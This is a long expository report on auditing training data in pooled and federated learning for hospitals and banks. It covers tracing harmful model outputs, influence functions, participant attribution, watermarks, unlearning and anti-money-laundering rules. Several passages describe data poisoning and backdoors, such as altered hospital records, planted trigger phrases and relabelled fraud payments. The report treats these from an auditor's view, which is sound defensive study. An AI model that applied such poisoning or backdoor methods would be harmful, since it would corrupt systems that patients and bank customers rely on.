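Abtahi estimates that discovering poisoned contributions from a hospital in a federated project would take over a year, compared with 6 to 12 months for a poisoned radiology system. The federated attacker controls a whole institution, while the radiology attacker is an insider with access to the image archive, so the estimates don't show which arrangement is safer. Both figures are also judgements, and no published experiment appears to compare the two arrangements with the same attacker.

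For a fair comparison, suppose an attacker can do nothing except alter 250 of one hospital's 20,000 records. If clean records push a parameter by 1 on average and each altered record pushes it by −9, the hospital's update falls from 1 to about 0.88. Updates from the four honest hospitals in the earlier example differed by up to 0.3, so a coordinator would have little reason to suspect an attack. An auditor with access to the records could screen all 20,000, or check a sample of about 240 against patients' charts and probably find an altered one.

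If the operator of a pooled dataset has kept a label for the source of each record, it can also train on each hospital's share separately and compare the results, which gives it everything the updates would have shown. A coordinator that receives only updates can't reliably reconstruct the records from them. With an equally strong attacker, a poisoned hospital should therefore be at least as easy to find in pooled data, provided that the operator makes this comparison.

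Federated learning has a practical advantage if the operator wouldn't otherwise check each hospital's data, because it produces a separate update for each hospital in every round. If a hospital had reversed all its sepsis labels, its update might stand out immediately, without anyone opening a patient's record. Secure aggregation removes that advantage because the operator can see neither the records nor the separate updates.

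## Tracing a harmful output to a user, a model and its training data

Checks on records and updates will miss some problems, and the first sign of one may be a bad answer from a model already in use. Suppose the three hospitals also have a triage model, a language model that reads a nurse's description of a patient and recommends how soon a doctor should see them. A nurse describes a woman who is 34 weeks pregnant, with a severe headache and blurred vision, and the model recommends sending her home to rest. Her symptoms are warning signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and she needs a doctor at once. Over the next week, staff find more bad advice from the model, all of it about pregnant women.

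An investigator needs to identify who made the request, its exact wording, the version of the model that answered, and the training data that contributed to the answer. The training data comes last because, without the exact wording and the right version, the investigator may be unable to reproduce the answer and would then have to guess which training data to examine.

### Finding the request and the version

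A useful log records the user's account, the time, the full question and answer, and a hash of the model's parameters. It should also record the random seed, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently next time. The question's wording could show that the nurse forgot to mention the pregnancy, or that somebody was trying to provoke a bad answer. Most urgently, the hospitals can search the log for other pregnant patients who were sent home. The log contains patients' details, so it needs the same protection as their records.

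If the hospitals trained the model in a central data lake and its operator runs it as an online service, the records needed to trace a harmful output are all in one place. The investigator can search every hospital's queries and may find that the bad advice began with the version released on 3 March. The operator can then switch everyone back to February's version. A model kept inside a trusted research environment (TRE) offers the same advantages, but the log is kept by the platform's operator rather than the model's builder. In either case the log identifies only an account, which somebody else may have borrowed, as happened at UK Biobank.

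With federated learning, each hospital normally has its own copy of the finished model and its own logs. The first hospital might keep every question, the second only error messages, and the third nothing older than 30 days. The second may also have trained its copy further on its own patients' data, and the third may still be running February's version. Comparing hashes would show whether a copy differs from the official one, but the hash would also change if the IT staff had compressed the parameters to run the model on a cheaper computer. Putting the same question to the official version is more informative. If that version consistently recommends seeing a doctor and the local copy consistently recommends rest, the local changes probably caused the harmful output.

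Whether queries can be traced to a user depends on who holds the finished model, however the training data is arranged. A data lake operator that sells copies of its model can no longer see the queries, and neither can a trusted research environment (TRE) once a model has passed the output check and been released. Hospitals that use federated learning could appoint one company to run the finished model and log its use. But in ordinary federated averaging, every participant receives the current model in each round, so any of them could keep a copy that is nearly as good as the finished one.

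If a copy turns up where it shouldn't, the investigator also needs to know who passed it on. *ZK-Trace* (2026), designed for organisations that jointly monitor interference with satellite navigation, tests whether the copy sent to each recipient can be traced back to that recipient. A mark shared by the whole group would show only that the copy came from the project. Individually marked copies have different hashes, so the coordinator would have to keep a list of the hashes. Even an individual mark would identify only the organisation, not the person who leaked the file or typed the question.

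### Searching the training text

Once the investigator can reproduce the bad answer, the simplest way to look for its source is to search the training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. The system can search 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) in a few seconds because the developers sorted the text in advance, much like an index that lists every position in every document alphabetically by the words that follow it.

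For each answer, the system:

1. Finds the longest runs of words that appear exactly in the training data, and drops any run that is part of a longer one.
2. Keeps the most unusual runs, judged by how rare their words are. For an answer of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. Retrieves up to ten documents for each run.
4. Ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer.

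In a test on 98 conversations, the search took 4.46 seconds on average. It runs on an ordinary server with 64 virtual processors and 40 terabytes of fast storage, and needs no graphics chips. The hospitals' own notes would fit on a much smaller machine. But if the triage model started from another company's language model, the hospitals could search only the data they added themselves.

A matching document may not have caused the answer. "Go home and rest" probably appears in thousands of notes about colds and sprained ankles, and deleting any one of them would change nothing. The model could also have learned the phrase from one set of notes and the habit of applying it to pregnant women from another. The training data that caused the answer might contain none of these words, for example if one hospital's records put pregnant women with headaches in a category coded "5". Liu and colleagues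 warn against treating the matches as causes, or even as evidence that the answer is true.

The search can also miss a source that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top, because each new name broke up the matching text.

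### Estimating the influence of a record

Data attribution tries to answer the causal question, which is how the model's output would differ if a given record had not been in the training data. The direct way to find out is to remove the record and train again. Doing this for each of 10,000 records would take 10,000 training runs, so researchers estimate the results with influence functions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

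$$I(z,z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training record and $z'$ is the question with its bad answer. $L$ is the model's error, which is low when the model assigns the text a high probability. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how quickly the error changes with each parameter. The Hessian $H$ describes how the average error over all the training data curves as the parameters change, and therefore how strongly the data constrains them.

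Suppose a model has one parameter, the gradient is 2 for the bad answer and 3 for a training record, and $H$ is 4. The score is 2 × 3 / 4 = 1.5. It is positive, so removing the record should make the bad answer less likely. Dividing the score by the number of training records, here 10,000, gives the predicted change in error, 0.00015. If $H$ were 40, the score would be 0.15, because the other records would keep the parameter almost where it was.

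A real model has far too many parameters for this calculation. With a billion parameters, $H$ would have a billion rows and columns. The simplest shortcut is to ignore $H$ and measure how similar the two gradients are. Other methods, such as K-FAC and TrackStar, replace $H$ with a much smaller approximation.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a point of lowest error, with the error rising in every direction from there. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Sindlinger and colleagues cite research showing that the standard mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates, so that it no longer predicts the effect of removing a record. Removing one record at a time can also hide the effect of a group. If 250 poisoned notes all train the model to do the same thing, removing any one of them may make no difference.

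### How accurate are the estimates?

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods against the results of retraining GPT-2, a small language model, 400 times on different selections of data. In the table, 1 means a method ranked the outcomes perfectly and 0 means it ranked them no better than chance.

| Method | What it needs besides the data | Agreement with retraining |
|---|---|---|
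| MAGIC | A training run with its intermediate states saved | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints from training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC | The finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model | 0.18 |

MAGIC is much better because it works backwards through the whole training run instead of relying on the finished model. An overseer who wants reliable attribution should therefore require the builder to keep checkpoints, or everything needed to repeat the run. If a hospital fine-tunes a downloaded model, it can use MAGIC for the fine-tuning but not for the earlier training.

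The methods that need less computation often find related records instead of the responsible ones. Sindlinger and colleagues removed all sentences that could teach a model a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and trained a second model without them. They then checked whether influence functions pointed to the removed sentences for things that only the first model had learned. For one pattern, sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked examples were of the right kind. For facts, the best result was 35%. In the Wikipedia experiment, 66% of the top examples for a fact such as Paris being the capital of France mentioned only one of the two names. In the triage case, the investigator might similarly get a list of notes that mention pregnancy or headaches, few of which show a wrong decision.

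An attacker usually plants many similar records, which makes the task harder. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts, so that only the documents they had written could be the source. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. For TRAK, another common method, the share fell from about 90% to below 10%, and adding irrelevant documents phrased like the questions reduced it almost to zero. Keyword search did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

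Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the way these methods score a document. The methods average over all its tokens, though only a few may contain the fact, and they give little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. Changing the error measure and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of the right documents that the methods found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In a separate test on real facts, the team removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained the model. Accuracy dropped by 30% without the two changes and by 46% with them. This is a big improvement as of October 2026, but such a score alone is not yet enough to support a finding of blame.

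The computing required is now manageable for a hospital. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly four high-end graphics chips could score 512-token passages with K-FAC. The chips scored 375 passages a second for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 5.9 a second for one with 110 billion. At those speeds, 10,000 patient notes of the same length would take 27 seconds with the small model and 28 minutes with the large one. Scoring 100 million passages would take about three days with the small model and six and a half months with the large one, although more chips would shorten this.

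### Testing the suspects by retraining

Influence scores are most useful for choosing which records to remove when retraining a model. Suppose the highest-ranked 200 notes about the pregnant women include 150 from one hospital, where a faulty form assigned low priority to any patient without a fever. The investigator retrains the model without these 200 notes, and separately without 200 picked at random. If the bad advice disappears only in the first case, the suspect notes very likely contributed to it. Training each version several times with different seeds would guard against a chance result.

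Quirke and colleagues made a similar comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on text related to biological weapons. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked as most influential raised the model's error on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing a random 10%.

The operator of a data lake can run the whole procedure, from text search to retraining, and so can the operator of a TRE if it has kept the extract and the researchers' code. Neither operator can tell from the result whether anyone meant harm.

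### Which hospital contributed to the answer?

In federated learning, the coordinator cannot calculate a gradient for a patient's record. Each hospital could score its own notes with the shared model and report only the results, but a hospital with something to hide might leave some results out. The coordinator can instead try to find out which hospital's version of the model contributed most to the harmful output.

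Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, do this by splitting up the average. In the earlier example of federated averaging, the three hospitals contributed 0.02, 0.12 and 0.54 to one parameter's shared value of 0.68. If the model multiplies this parameter by an input of 10, the result is 6.8, of which 0.2 comes from the first hospital, 1.2 from the second and 5.4 from the third. TraceFL repeats this throughout the network and adds up each hospital's contributions:

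$$T_k = \sum_j \beta_j\, c_j\, p_k \sum_i w_{k,j,i}\, z_{j,i}$$

Hospital $k$ holds a share $p_k$ of the records, and $w_{k,j,i}$ are its own values for the parameters of unit $j$. The inputs $z_{j,i}$ come from running the shared model on the case in question. The factor $c_j$ measures how strongly the unit affected the answer, and $\beta_j$ gives more weight to later layers of the network. The hospital with the largest total ranks first.

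In tests on medical images, ordinary pictures and text, TraceFL identified a correct participant, such as a hospital, about 99% of the time. A participant counted as correct if its training data included the category the model had predicted. If four hospitals all had images of the same disease, naming any of them would count, whether or not the model's answer depended on that hospital's data. In a more demanding test, one of ten participants had wrong labels, and TraceFL had to identify which participant was responsible for the model's mistakes. It was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 32% for an older method that works only on images.

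The calculation covers one round of training, but each hospital starts that round from a model that reflects all the hospitals' earlier training. A hospital that taught the model the bad advice in round 10 but did not take part in round 50 would receive no score for round 50. An investigator should therefore look at several rounds, which is possible only if the coordinator has kept the updates.

*ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to language models by calculating each participant's contribution to every token of an answer and adding these up. To test the method on cases where they knew who was responsible, the researchers planted a trigger phrase in some participants' data that made the model refuse to answer. ProToken identified the responsible participants 98.6% of the time on average, and over 92% of the time with 55 participants. A planted phrase with an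 unusual response is much easier to trace than ordinary bad advice, which would have no single source if all three hospitals had underestimated the seriousness of headaches in pregnancy.

Both methods need each participant's own version of the model, which secure aggregation hides. *FedAttr* (2026) tries to identify the participants whose data contains documents with a watermark, a hidden statistical mark, when the coordinator sees only the sums of updates from groups above a minimum size. As with group testing, easier tracing means less privacy, because such a coordinator could in principle obtain one hospital's update by subtracting the total for nine other hospitals from the total for all ten.

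Participants might also try to manipulate the attribution. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) points out that research on protecting federated learning often assumes that nobody wants to do this. A hospital would want a low score if it faced blame, and a high score if it were paid according to its contribution.

### Watermarks and robust aggregation

A participant may want proof that its data went into the shared model, either to claim payment or because it suspects the coordinator of leaving the data out. Huang, Shao and Baluta tested whether watermarks in AI-written training text could provide that proof in *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (October 2025).

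The main watermark is added while a language model writes the text. At each step, a program uses a secret key to label part of the vocabulary "green" and makes those tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice, but a model trained on the text picks up the preference. To test for it, the participant has the trained model predict the marked text and counts the green tokens among its predictions. If half the vocabulary is green, a model without the preference should predict about 500 green tokens in 1,000. A count of 560 would occur by chance only about once in 14,000 tests.

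Huang and colleagues simulated 30 participants that jointly fine-tuned small language models, with two, five or nine of them using watermarked text. They compared plain averaging with RandEigen, a robust aggregation method that removes unusual updates before averaging. The table gives p-values for a model with 160 million parameters. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if the model had never trained on the watermarked text.

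| Participants with watermarked text | Plain averaging | Robust aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 30 | 0.001 | 0.55 |
| 5 of 30 | 0.00000009 | 0.52 |
| 9 of 30 | 0.00000000000003 | 0.73 |

The watermark was easy to detect with plain averaging, with a p-value of about $10^{-24}$ in one experiment on a larger model. Robust aggregation made it undetectable in every case. The watermarked text produced unusual updates, and RandEigen removed almost all of them. About half the participants it removed had no watermarked text, but the model's error rose by at most 0.34%, so the coordinator had little reason to notice the removals or worry about them.

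To test whether the updates stood out because the text was AI-written rather than because it was watermarked, Huang and colleagues gave every participant AI-written text. The watermark still disappeared. A stronger watermark was easier to detect under plain averaging, but it also made the updates easier to filter out. A second type of watermark, which distorts the text less, was undetectable even with plain averaging.

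In the experiments, the coordinator is an opponent trying to erase the evidence, but a coordinator using the same method in good faith to stop poisoning would erase it too. This conflict between stopping poisoning and keeping the evidence may be more or less severe in real projects, since the study used one family of models and one robust method, and the participants without watermarks all had similar data.

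This watermark would not suit the three hospitals anyway. It requires AI-written text, so a hospital would have to rewrite its patient notes with AI, which no hospital should do just to make them traceable. The participants in the study also shared one secret key, so a positive test would show that marked text had reached the model, but not whose it was. Signed receipts, like those proposed for the recordings of brain activity, would suit a hospital better.

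### Removing the influence of bad records

Once the investigator has found the source, the hospitals should first withdraw the faulty version and block the account of anyone who misused the model. They can then try to remove the influence of the bad records, a process called unlearning. The most reliable way is to train a new model without those records. For a large model, retraining may be too expensive, so researchers have developed approximate methods that adjust the existing parameters.

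Deleting the faulty notes may not be enough to make the triage model safe. If they were most of the notes about pregnant women, a model retrained without them would have little to learn from and might still give bad advice. The hospitals would then need to correct the notes or add better ones. Removing a whole hospital's data could be worse still if that hospital had the only maternity unit.

Patients who withdraw consent may also want proof that their data no longer affects the model. Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*, set out five goals for a federated project:

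- Completeness: the removed data no longer influences the model.
- Correctness: the parties followed the agreed procedure.
- Exclusivity: the removal left other participants' contributions intact.
- Timeliness: it happened without undue delay, which under EU data protection law normally means within a month.
- Reversibility: the participant can change its mind and have the data's influence restored.

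These goals can conflict. For example, keeping old checkpoints makes a removal reversible, but the checkpoints still contain what the participant wanted removed. Nguyen and colleagues also compare four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic proof | Somebody carried out the agreed calculation correctly | Slow to produce for large models |
| Attestation from protected hardware | The right program was loaded | Doesn't guarantee that the program finished, and memory is limited |
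| Shared tamper-evident ledger | What the parties recorded, and when | Doesn't prove that the calculation was right |
| Tests on the new model | Whether traces of the data are still detectable | Can't show that anyone followed the procedure |

None of them proves that an approximate method has completely removed a record's influence. Even a perfect cryptographic proof could show only that the coordinator had run the algorithm, not that the algorithm works well. Tests could show that the model now tells the woman with the headache to see a doctor, but it might still give the old advice if the headache were described slightly differently. Membership inference is a weak test for a single patient's record, so a negative result would give little assurance to someone who had withdrawn.

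Nguyen and colleagues judge approximate unlearning methods against a model retrained without the data. But a builder who has retrained the model for this comparison can use the new one instead. Retraining is the better choice when the model is small enough, and the builder could use a log like Liu and Sharma's to show that the new run left out the withdrawn records. For a larger model, the builder could first test the unlearning method on a smaller version, though success there wouldn't guarantee success on the full model.

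Retraining a federated model requires the hospitals to take part again, and some may have left the project. Each hospital must also replace its copy of the old model. The operator of a single hosted model can replace it for all users at once, but the coordinator of a federated project has to trust each hospital's report that it has deleted the old file.

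## Evidence from pooled and federated models in banking

Hospitals combine records mainly because each has too few patients. Banks have another reason to combine theirs, since criminals spread payments over several banks so that no single bank notices anything odd.

Money launderers split sums into small payments and pass them through long chains of accounts so that no single bank can follow the money, according to *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (Panth and Nigam, 2026). Suppose a gang wants to move €100,000 from drug sales. It pays €5,000 into each of twenty accounts, four at each of five banks, then sends all the money to a trading company at a sixth bank, which pays a supplier abroad. Each of the first five banks sees four modest deposits, and the sixth sees a company with twenty customers and a supplier. Only somebody with the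 payments from all six banks could follow the money from start to finish.

A bank may also have never seen a type of fraud that is common elsewhere. In Panth and Nigam's example, a high-street bank sees stolen debit cards used for many small purchases at petrol stations, while a bank for the wealthy sees single large purchases of luxury goods. Neither bank's model would detect the type of fraud seen at the other.

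Pooling the payments helps with both difficulties. Ordinary federated averaging helps mainly with the second, because each bank trains only on its own payments. The shared model can learn what one link in a chain tends to look like, but training doesn't connect money leaving one bank with the same money arriving at another.

Consent is only one of the legal grounds for using personal data under EU law, so Panth and Nigam go too far in claiming that European and Californian privacy laws prohibit banks from pooling such data without customers' explicit consent. Five Dutch banks pooled their payment data, although the legal basis was disputed throughout.

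### Transaction Monitoring Netherlands

ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and De Volksbank founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020. They had already run a pilot using a year's payments, which they put on a system at one of the five banks. Couvée (2020) reports in *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring* that the pilot exposed previously unknown criminal schemes, including cocaine-smuggling plots that used importers of Latin American fruit and vegetables.

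The best public evidence of what TMNL's approach could detect is thin. It comes from the project's own programme manager and includes no numbers. *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (Siegers, 2024), an article by a member of TMNL's staff, describes the aim as finding patterns "not visible to individual banks in isolation". There appears to be no public total for the alerts TMNL later sent or the crimes they uncovered.

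It is also unclear how much of the work involved machine learning. In 2020 a compliance chief at ABN AMRO expected fixed rules to make up about 80% of the system if it started at once, and the share of models to grow after that. A rule might flag large cash withdrawals or frequent transfers to risky countries. An auditor can read such a rule without asking what data it came from, so a system built mostly from rules avoids much of the problem of auditing training data.

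Under the plan, TMNL would alert every bank in a suspicious chain, but only about that bank's own customers. Each bank would investigate alone and decide whether to file a report with the Dutch financial intelligence unit, a public body. To respect privacy law and avoid tipping off suspects, the banks would not tell TMNL what they found.

TMNL would therefore not have learned which of its alerts were false. That is a serious gap, because 95% of the alerts from banks' ordinary rule-based systems turn out not to show suspicious activity, according to Couvée. An overseer at TMNL could have traced every alert to the payments behind it, but would have had to ask five banks whether the alerts were right.

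The plan also included regular independent audits to make sure that TMNL obeyed the law and kept to its purpose. The audit results don't appear to be public either. Even a thorough audit of this kind might not examine which payments a particular model was trained on.

Critics objected to the pooling itself. Mondaq's *Joint Approach To Money Laundering By Dutch Banks Under Fire* (2024), an article by a firm that sells compliance advice, reports that TMNL collected payments above €100 from customers of every risk level. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, and other critics called this "mass surveillance" and a "dragnet". The article also claims that the banks could look through each other's data on a large scale. This conflicts with the design Couvée described, in which the data sat in one place but each bank saw only alerts about its own customers.

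In July 2024 the banks decided that TMNL's way of working was incompatible with the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, according to O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*. The Paypers' *TMNL adapts its operations to the AMLR* (2024) reports that TMNL would stop its existing work and redesign itself for the new rules.

### What EU law allows from July 2027

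Those rules are in Article 75 of the regulation, the European Union's *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (2024). They apply from 10 July 2027, according to AMLA (2026), the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority. Banks and other firms with duties to prevent money laundering may then form partnerships and share customers' details, transactions and risk assessments with each other. But they may do so only for a customer who meets one of three conditions:

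- The customer's behaviour or transactions carry a higher risk of money laundering or terrorist financing.
- The customer is in one of the situations that the regulation lists elsewhere, such as those involving certain foreign countries.
- The bank needs more information to work out whether the customer is high-risk.

TMNL's approach clearly doesn't fit, because it pooled payments whatever the customer's risk. But the third condition could be fairly broad, depending on how much doubt a bank needs before it can ask others about a customer.

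An overseer would get a better trail of evidence than most federated health projects provide. Before a partnership starts, supervisors must verify that it has the means to comply and has assessed the risks to personal data. The banks must record every exchange. If a bank turns a customer away partly because of shared information, its file must state that the information came from the partnership. Banks may share AI-generated results only if people have adequately overseen the process. Supervisors can also require the banks to commission an independent audit and hand over the results.

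The rules are better suited to investigating particular customers than to training a model. A detector has to learn what ordinary payments look like, and it would learn this poorly from shared data on risky customers alone. It is also unclear whether the rules would allow another discovery like the cocaine scheme. If no bank had reason to suspect the fruit importers, or to collect more information about them, the rules would have kept their payments out of the shared data.

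Article 75 does not mention federated learning or model updates. Because an update can sometimes reveal the records used to produce it, a supervisor might treat sending one as sharing customers' information. AMLA and the European Data Protection Board are writing joint guidelines that could settle this, but they plan to consult on a draft only in the first half of 2027, so the final version may arrive after the rules take effect. Deloitte's *Article 75* (2024) points out that supervisors also need to clarify when they would require an audit. Deloitte worked on TMNL's design and has an interest in such partnerships going ahead.

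### Swift's trials

Swift, the cooperative that runs the main messaging network for international payments, has tested the federated alternative with 13 banks. Swift (2025) describes two trials. In one, banks used privacy technology to check each other's intelligence about suspicious accounts in real time. This could help to connect the links in a chain, but the banks did not train a shared model in this trial.

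In the other trial, a model was moved from bank to bank, trained on the data at each, and used to look for unusual transactions. The data consisted of ten million artificial transactions. The shared model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one bank's data.

"Twice as effective" could mean finding 80% of frauds instead of 40%, or 10% instead of 5%. Swift's announcement does not give either model's detection rate, or the number of honest payments each flagged by mistake. The organisers also already knew about the frauds, which were in data they had created for the purpose. Swift planned to recruit more banks and then run a second phase on real transactions, which would be a much better test.

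### The NVIDIA FLARE study

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (Roth, Tickoo and colleagues, March 2026) reports the figures missing from Swift's announcement, but no actual bank contributed data to the study. The researchers, some of whom work at J.P. Morgan, Bank of New York and Royal Bank of Canada, simulated five banks with software from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They generated 200,000 synthetic payments for each bank, of which 0.5% to 0.6% were fraudulent, and gave each bank a different mix of frauds.

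They compared models by F1, which takes account of both missed frauds and false alarms. After 20 rounds, the averages were:

| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Each bank alone | 0.643 |
| Federated averaging | 0.903 |
| All the data pooled | 0.925 |

As a rough guide, suppose a bank has 1,000 frauds and its model raises one false alarm for each fraud it misses. With an F1 of 0.643, the model would catch 643 frauds and raise 357 false alarms. With an F1 of 0.903, it would catch 903 and raise 97.

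Most of the improvement came from detecting types of fraud that a bank had never seen. Some banks scored above 0.94 on types missing from their own training data. This supports the argument that banks can learn from each other's experience, but the size of the gain depends on how the researchers divided the frauds among the banks. If every bank had started with examples of every type, training alone would presumably have worked much better.

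The team also trained models with noise added for differential privacy. After 100 rounds, F1 was 0.920 without noise, 0.879 with a loose privacy limit and 0.791 with a strict one. Roth and colleagues warn that even a drop of 0.04 would matter to a bank that handles large volumes of payments.

The researchers acknowledge several limitations. Their frauds followed fixed rules, whereas real criminals change tactics when a bank starts to catch them. The five banks held equal amounts of data. The researchers also assumed that every participant was honest, and they did not test poisoning.

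### Secure aggregation in small groups

Panth and Nigam divided a public set of 284,807 real card payments, made by Europeans in September 2013, among ten simulated banks according to payment size. Of these payments, 492 were fraudulent. The shared model caught 91.2% of the frauds in the test data, compared with an average of 68% for models trained on a single bank's data. The test data was a fifth of the payments and probably contained about 100 frauds, so the difference is about 23 cases. The percentages also don't count false alarms, so a model that flagged every payment would score 100%.

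Panth and Nigam mainly aimed to make secure aggregation practical for large groups of banks. In the original method, every pair of participants agrees on a mask, which means 499,500 pairs for 1,000 banks. They instead assign the banks at random to small groups in each round, and only banks in the same group exchange masks. Groups of 20 reduce the number of pairs to 9,500. They estimate that a round with 1,000 banks would take 12.4 seconds instead of 85.2, but they projected this from ten simulated banks on one machine.

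Each bank also sends a tag that lets the coordinator check its masked update. It works like this:

1. The bank commits to its masked update, say the two numbers 3 and 5.
2. The coordinator reveals two random numbers, say 2 and 7.
3. The bank multiplies the pairs and adds the results, which gives a tag of 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41.
4. The coordinator adds up the updates and the tags from all the banks, and checks that the totals match.

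If someone changed the 5 to a 6 in transit, the update would give 48 and the check would fail. But a bank that committed to a harmful update from the start would send a correct tag for it and pass. Panth and Nigam acknowledge that their tags detect inconsistent updates but not harmful ones.

The small groups could help an overseer identify a bank that kept sending extreme updates. The masks cancel within each group, so the coordinator can work out each group's total. The bank's group would have an unusual total each round, and because the groups are random, after several rounds only that bank would have been in all the unusual groups. However, the design requires the coordinator to keep nothing derived from the updates once it has combined them, so a supervisor who arrived a month later could not make this comparison.

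### Why good detection is no evidence of an auditable model

The four cases offer very different kinds of evidence:

| Case | Banks | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| TMNL's pilot | Five real banks | One year of real payments, pooled |
| Swift | 13 real banks | Ten million artificial transactions |
| Roth and colleagues | Five simulated banks | One million synthetic payments |
| Panth and Nigam | Ten simulated banks | 284,807 real card payments from 2013 |

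None of the three federated projects trained a model across real banks on their real payments. The projects make it plausible that sharing improves detection, particularly of unfamiliar frauds, but they provide no evidence that anybody could audit the training.

Detecting fraud and auditing a model are separate tasks. An employee at one bank could plant a backdoor in the shared model by taking fraudulent payments that share an unusual reference code and relabelling them as honest, without necessarily lowering the model's F1 score of 0.903. An auditor also could not tell from the score that another bank had trained on payments from customers whose data it had no right to use.

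Panth and Nigam describe their test on unseen payments as emulating a regulatory audit. A regulator could learn from it how many frauds the model catches, but not which bank's data shaped the model or whether that data was sound. Roth and colleagues analysed which inputs influenced their model's decisions and found, for example, that it relied on location to recognise one type of fraud. This analysis can help a bank explain why it blocked a payment, but it can't identify which bank's data led the model to treat the location as suspicious.

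### What American supervisors expect

Roth and colleagues presented that analysis as supporting the requirements of frameworks such as SR 11-7, American supervisors' 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models. A month later, on 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance also replaces a separate 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

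The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It covers models that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. It excludes simple fixed rules, so a monitoring system like the one TMNL first planned might fall largely outside it. For models that it does cover, the agencies describe good practice in several areas:

- Data: developers critically assess whether the data is relevant and of good quality, and validators review how they chose it.
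- Documentation: the bank keeps an inventory of its models, with enough information to understand their risks, and adequate records to help it keep operating and fix problems.
- Validation: experts with enough independence and influence to change things examine the model's design and compare its results with what really happened. They normally do this before the bank first uses the model, and the bank then monitors it for as long as it is in use.
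- Vendors: a bank that buys a model still needs to understand its design, performance and development data, even if the seller keeps the code and the data secret.

Supervisors can ask a bank about all of this, but the guidance gives them little power to make it change. The agencies say that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe banking.

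The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing quickly. It covers a conventional fraud detector like the one in the FLARE study, whether or not the banks trained it by federated learning, but not a language model that writes reports on suspicious customers or an AI agent that investigates them. Banks have to choose their own controls for generative and agentic systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, announced that the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including these kinds.

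### Who can document data that a bank has never seen?

Suppose five American banks train a fraud detector together, each with 200,000 payments, and a supervisor asks one of them about the training data. The bank can explain where its own payments came from, how it decided which were fraudulent and what it left out, but those payments are only a fifth of the data. Neither the bank nor the coordinator has seen the rest.

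The closest match in the guidance is the advice on vendors' models, since the bank would be using a model that others had partly built. But a vendor normally knows what data it trained its model on, even if it won't tell the customer, whereas nobody in a federated project has seen all the data. An operator of pooled data, such as TMNL, could at least describe all of it to every bank that used its models.

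The five banks could each fill in the same data sheet, giving the period, the number of payments, the share that were fraudulent, the definition of fraud and a hashed manifest of the files. Even basic figures would be useful. In the FLARE study, the average payment was about $25,000 at one simulated bank and $1.77 million at another, so a validator at the first bank would have reason to check whether the shared model suited its smaller payments. Differing definitions of fraud could matter just as much, because if one bank counts every disputed payment as fraud and another counts only proven cases, the model will learn from contradictory labels.

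A bank that receives a data sheet still has to trust the other bank's description of its data. Each bank's validators could test the shared model on their own payments and compare it with a model trained only on those payments. This fits the guidance well, since the guidance mentions benchmarking against other models. The test would show them whether the shared model worked for their customers. If it didn't, they could stop their own bank from using it, but they couldn't correct another bank's records. Attestation would not help with this, because it covers only the program.

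The most convincing arrangement would be for all five banks to let one auditor inspect their records. The auditor could check the data sheets against the files and report problems without revealing one bank's customers to another. None of the three federated projects describes such an audit. An audit would be harder to arrange across borders. Swift's participants included ANZ, BNY and Intesa Sanpaolo, based in Australia, the United States and Italy respectively. An American supervisor could question BNY about the shared model but would have a much weaker claim to see the records that the other two hold in their own countries.

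If a project counts as a partnership under Article 75, European supervisors can insist on an independent audit of how the partnership functions, which will put them in a stronger position than American supervisors. They would have to decide whether the audit includes the data behind the partnership's models.
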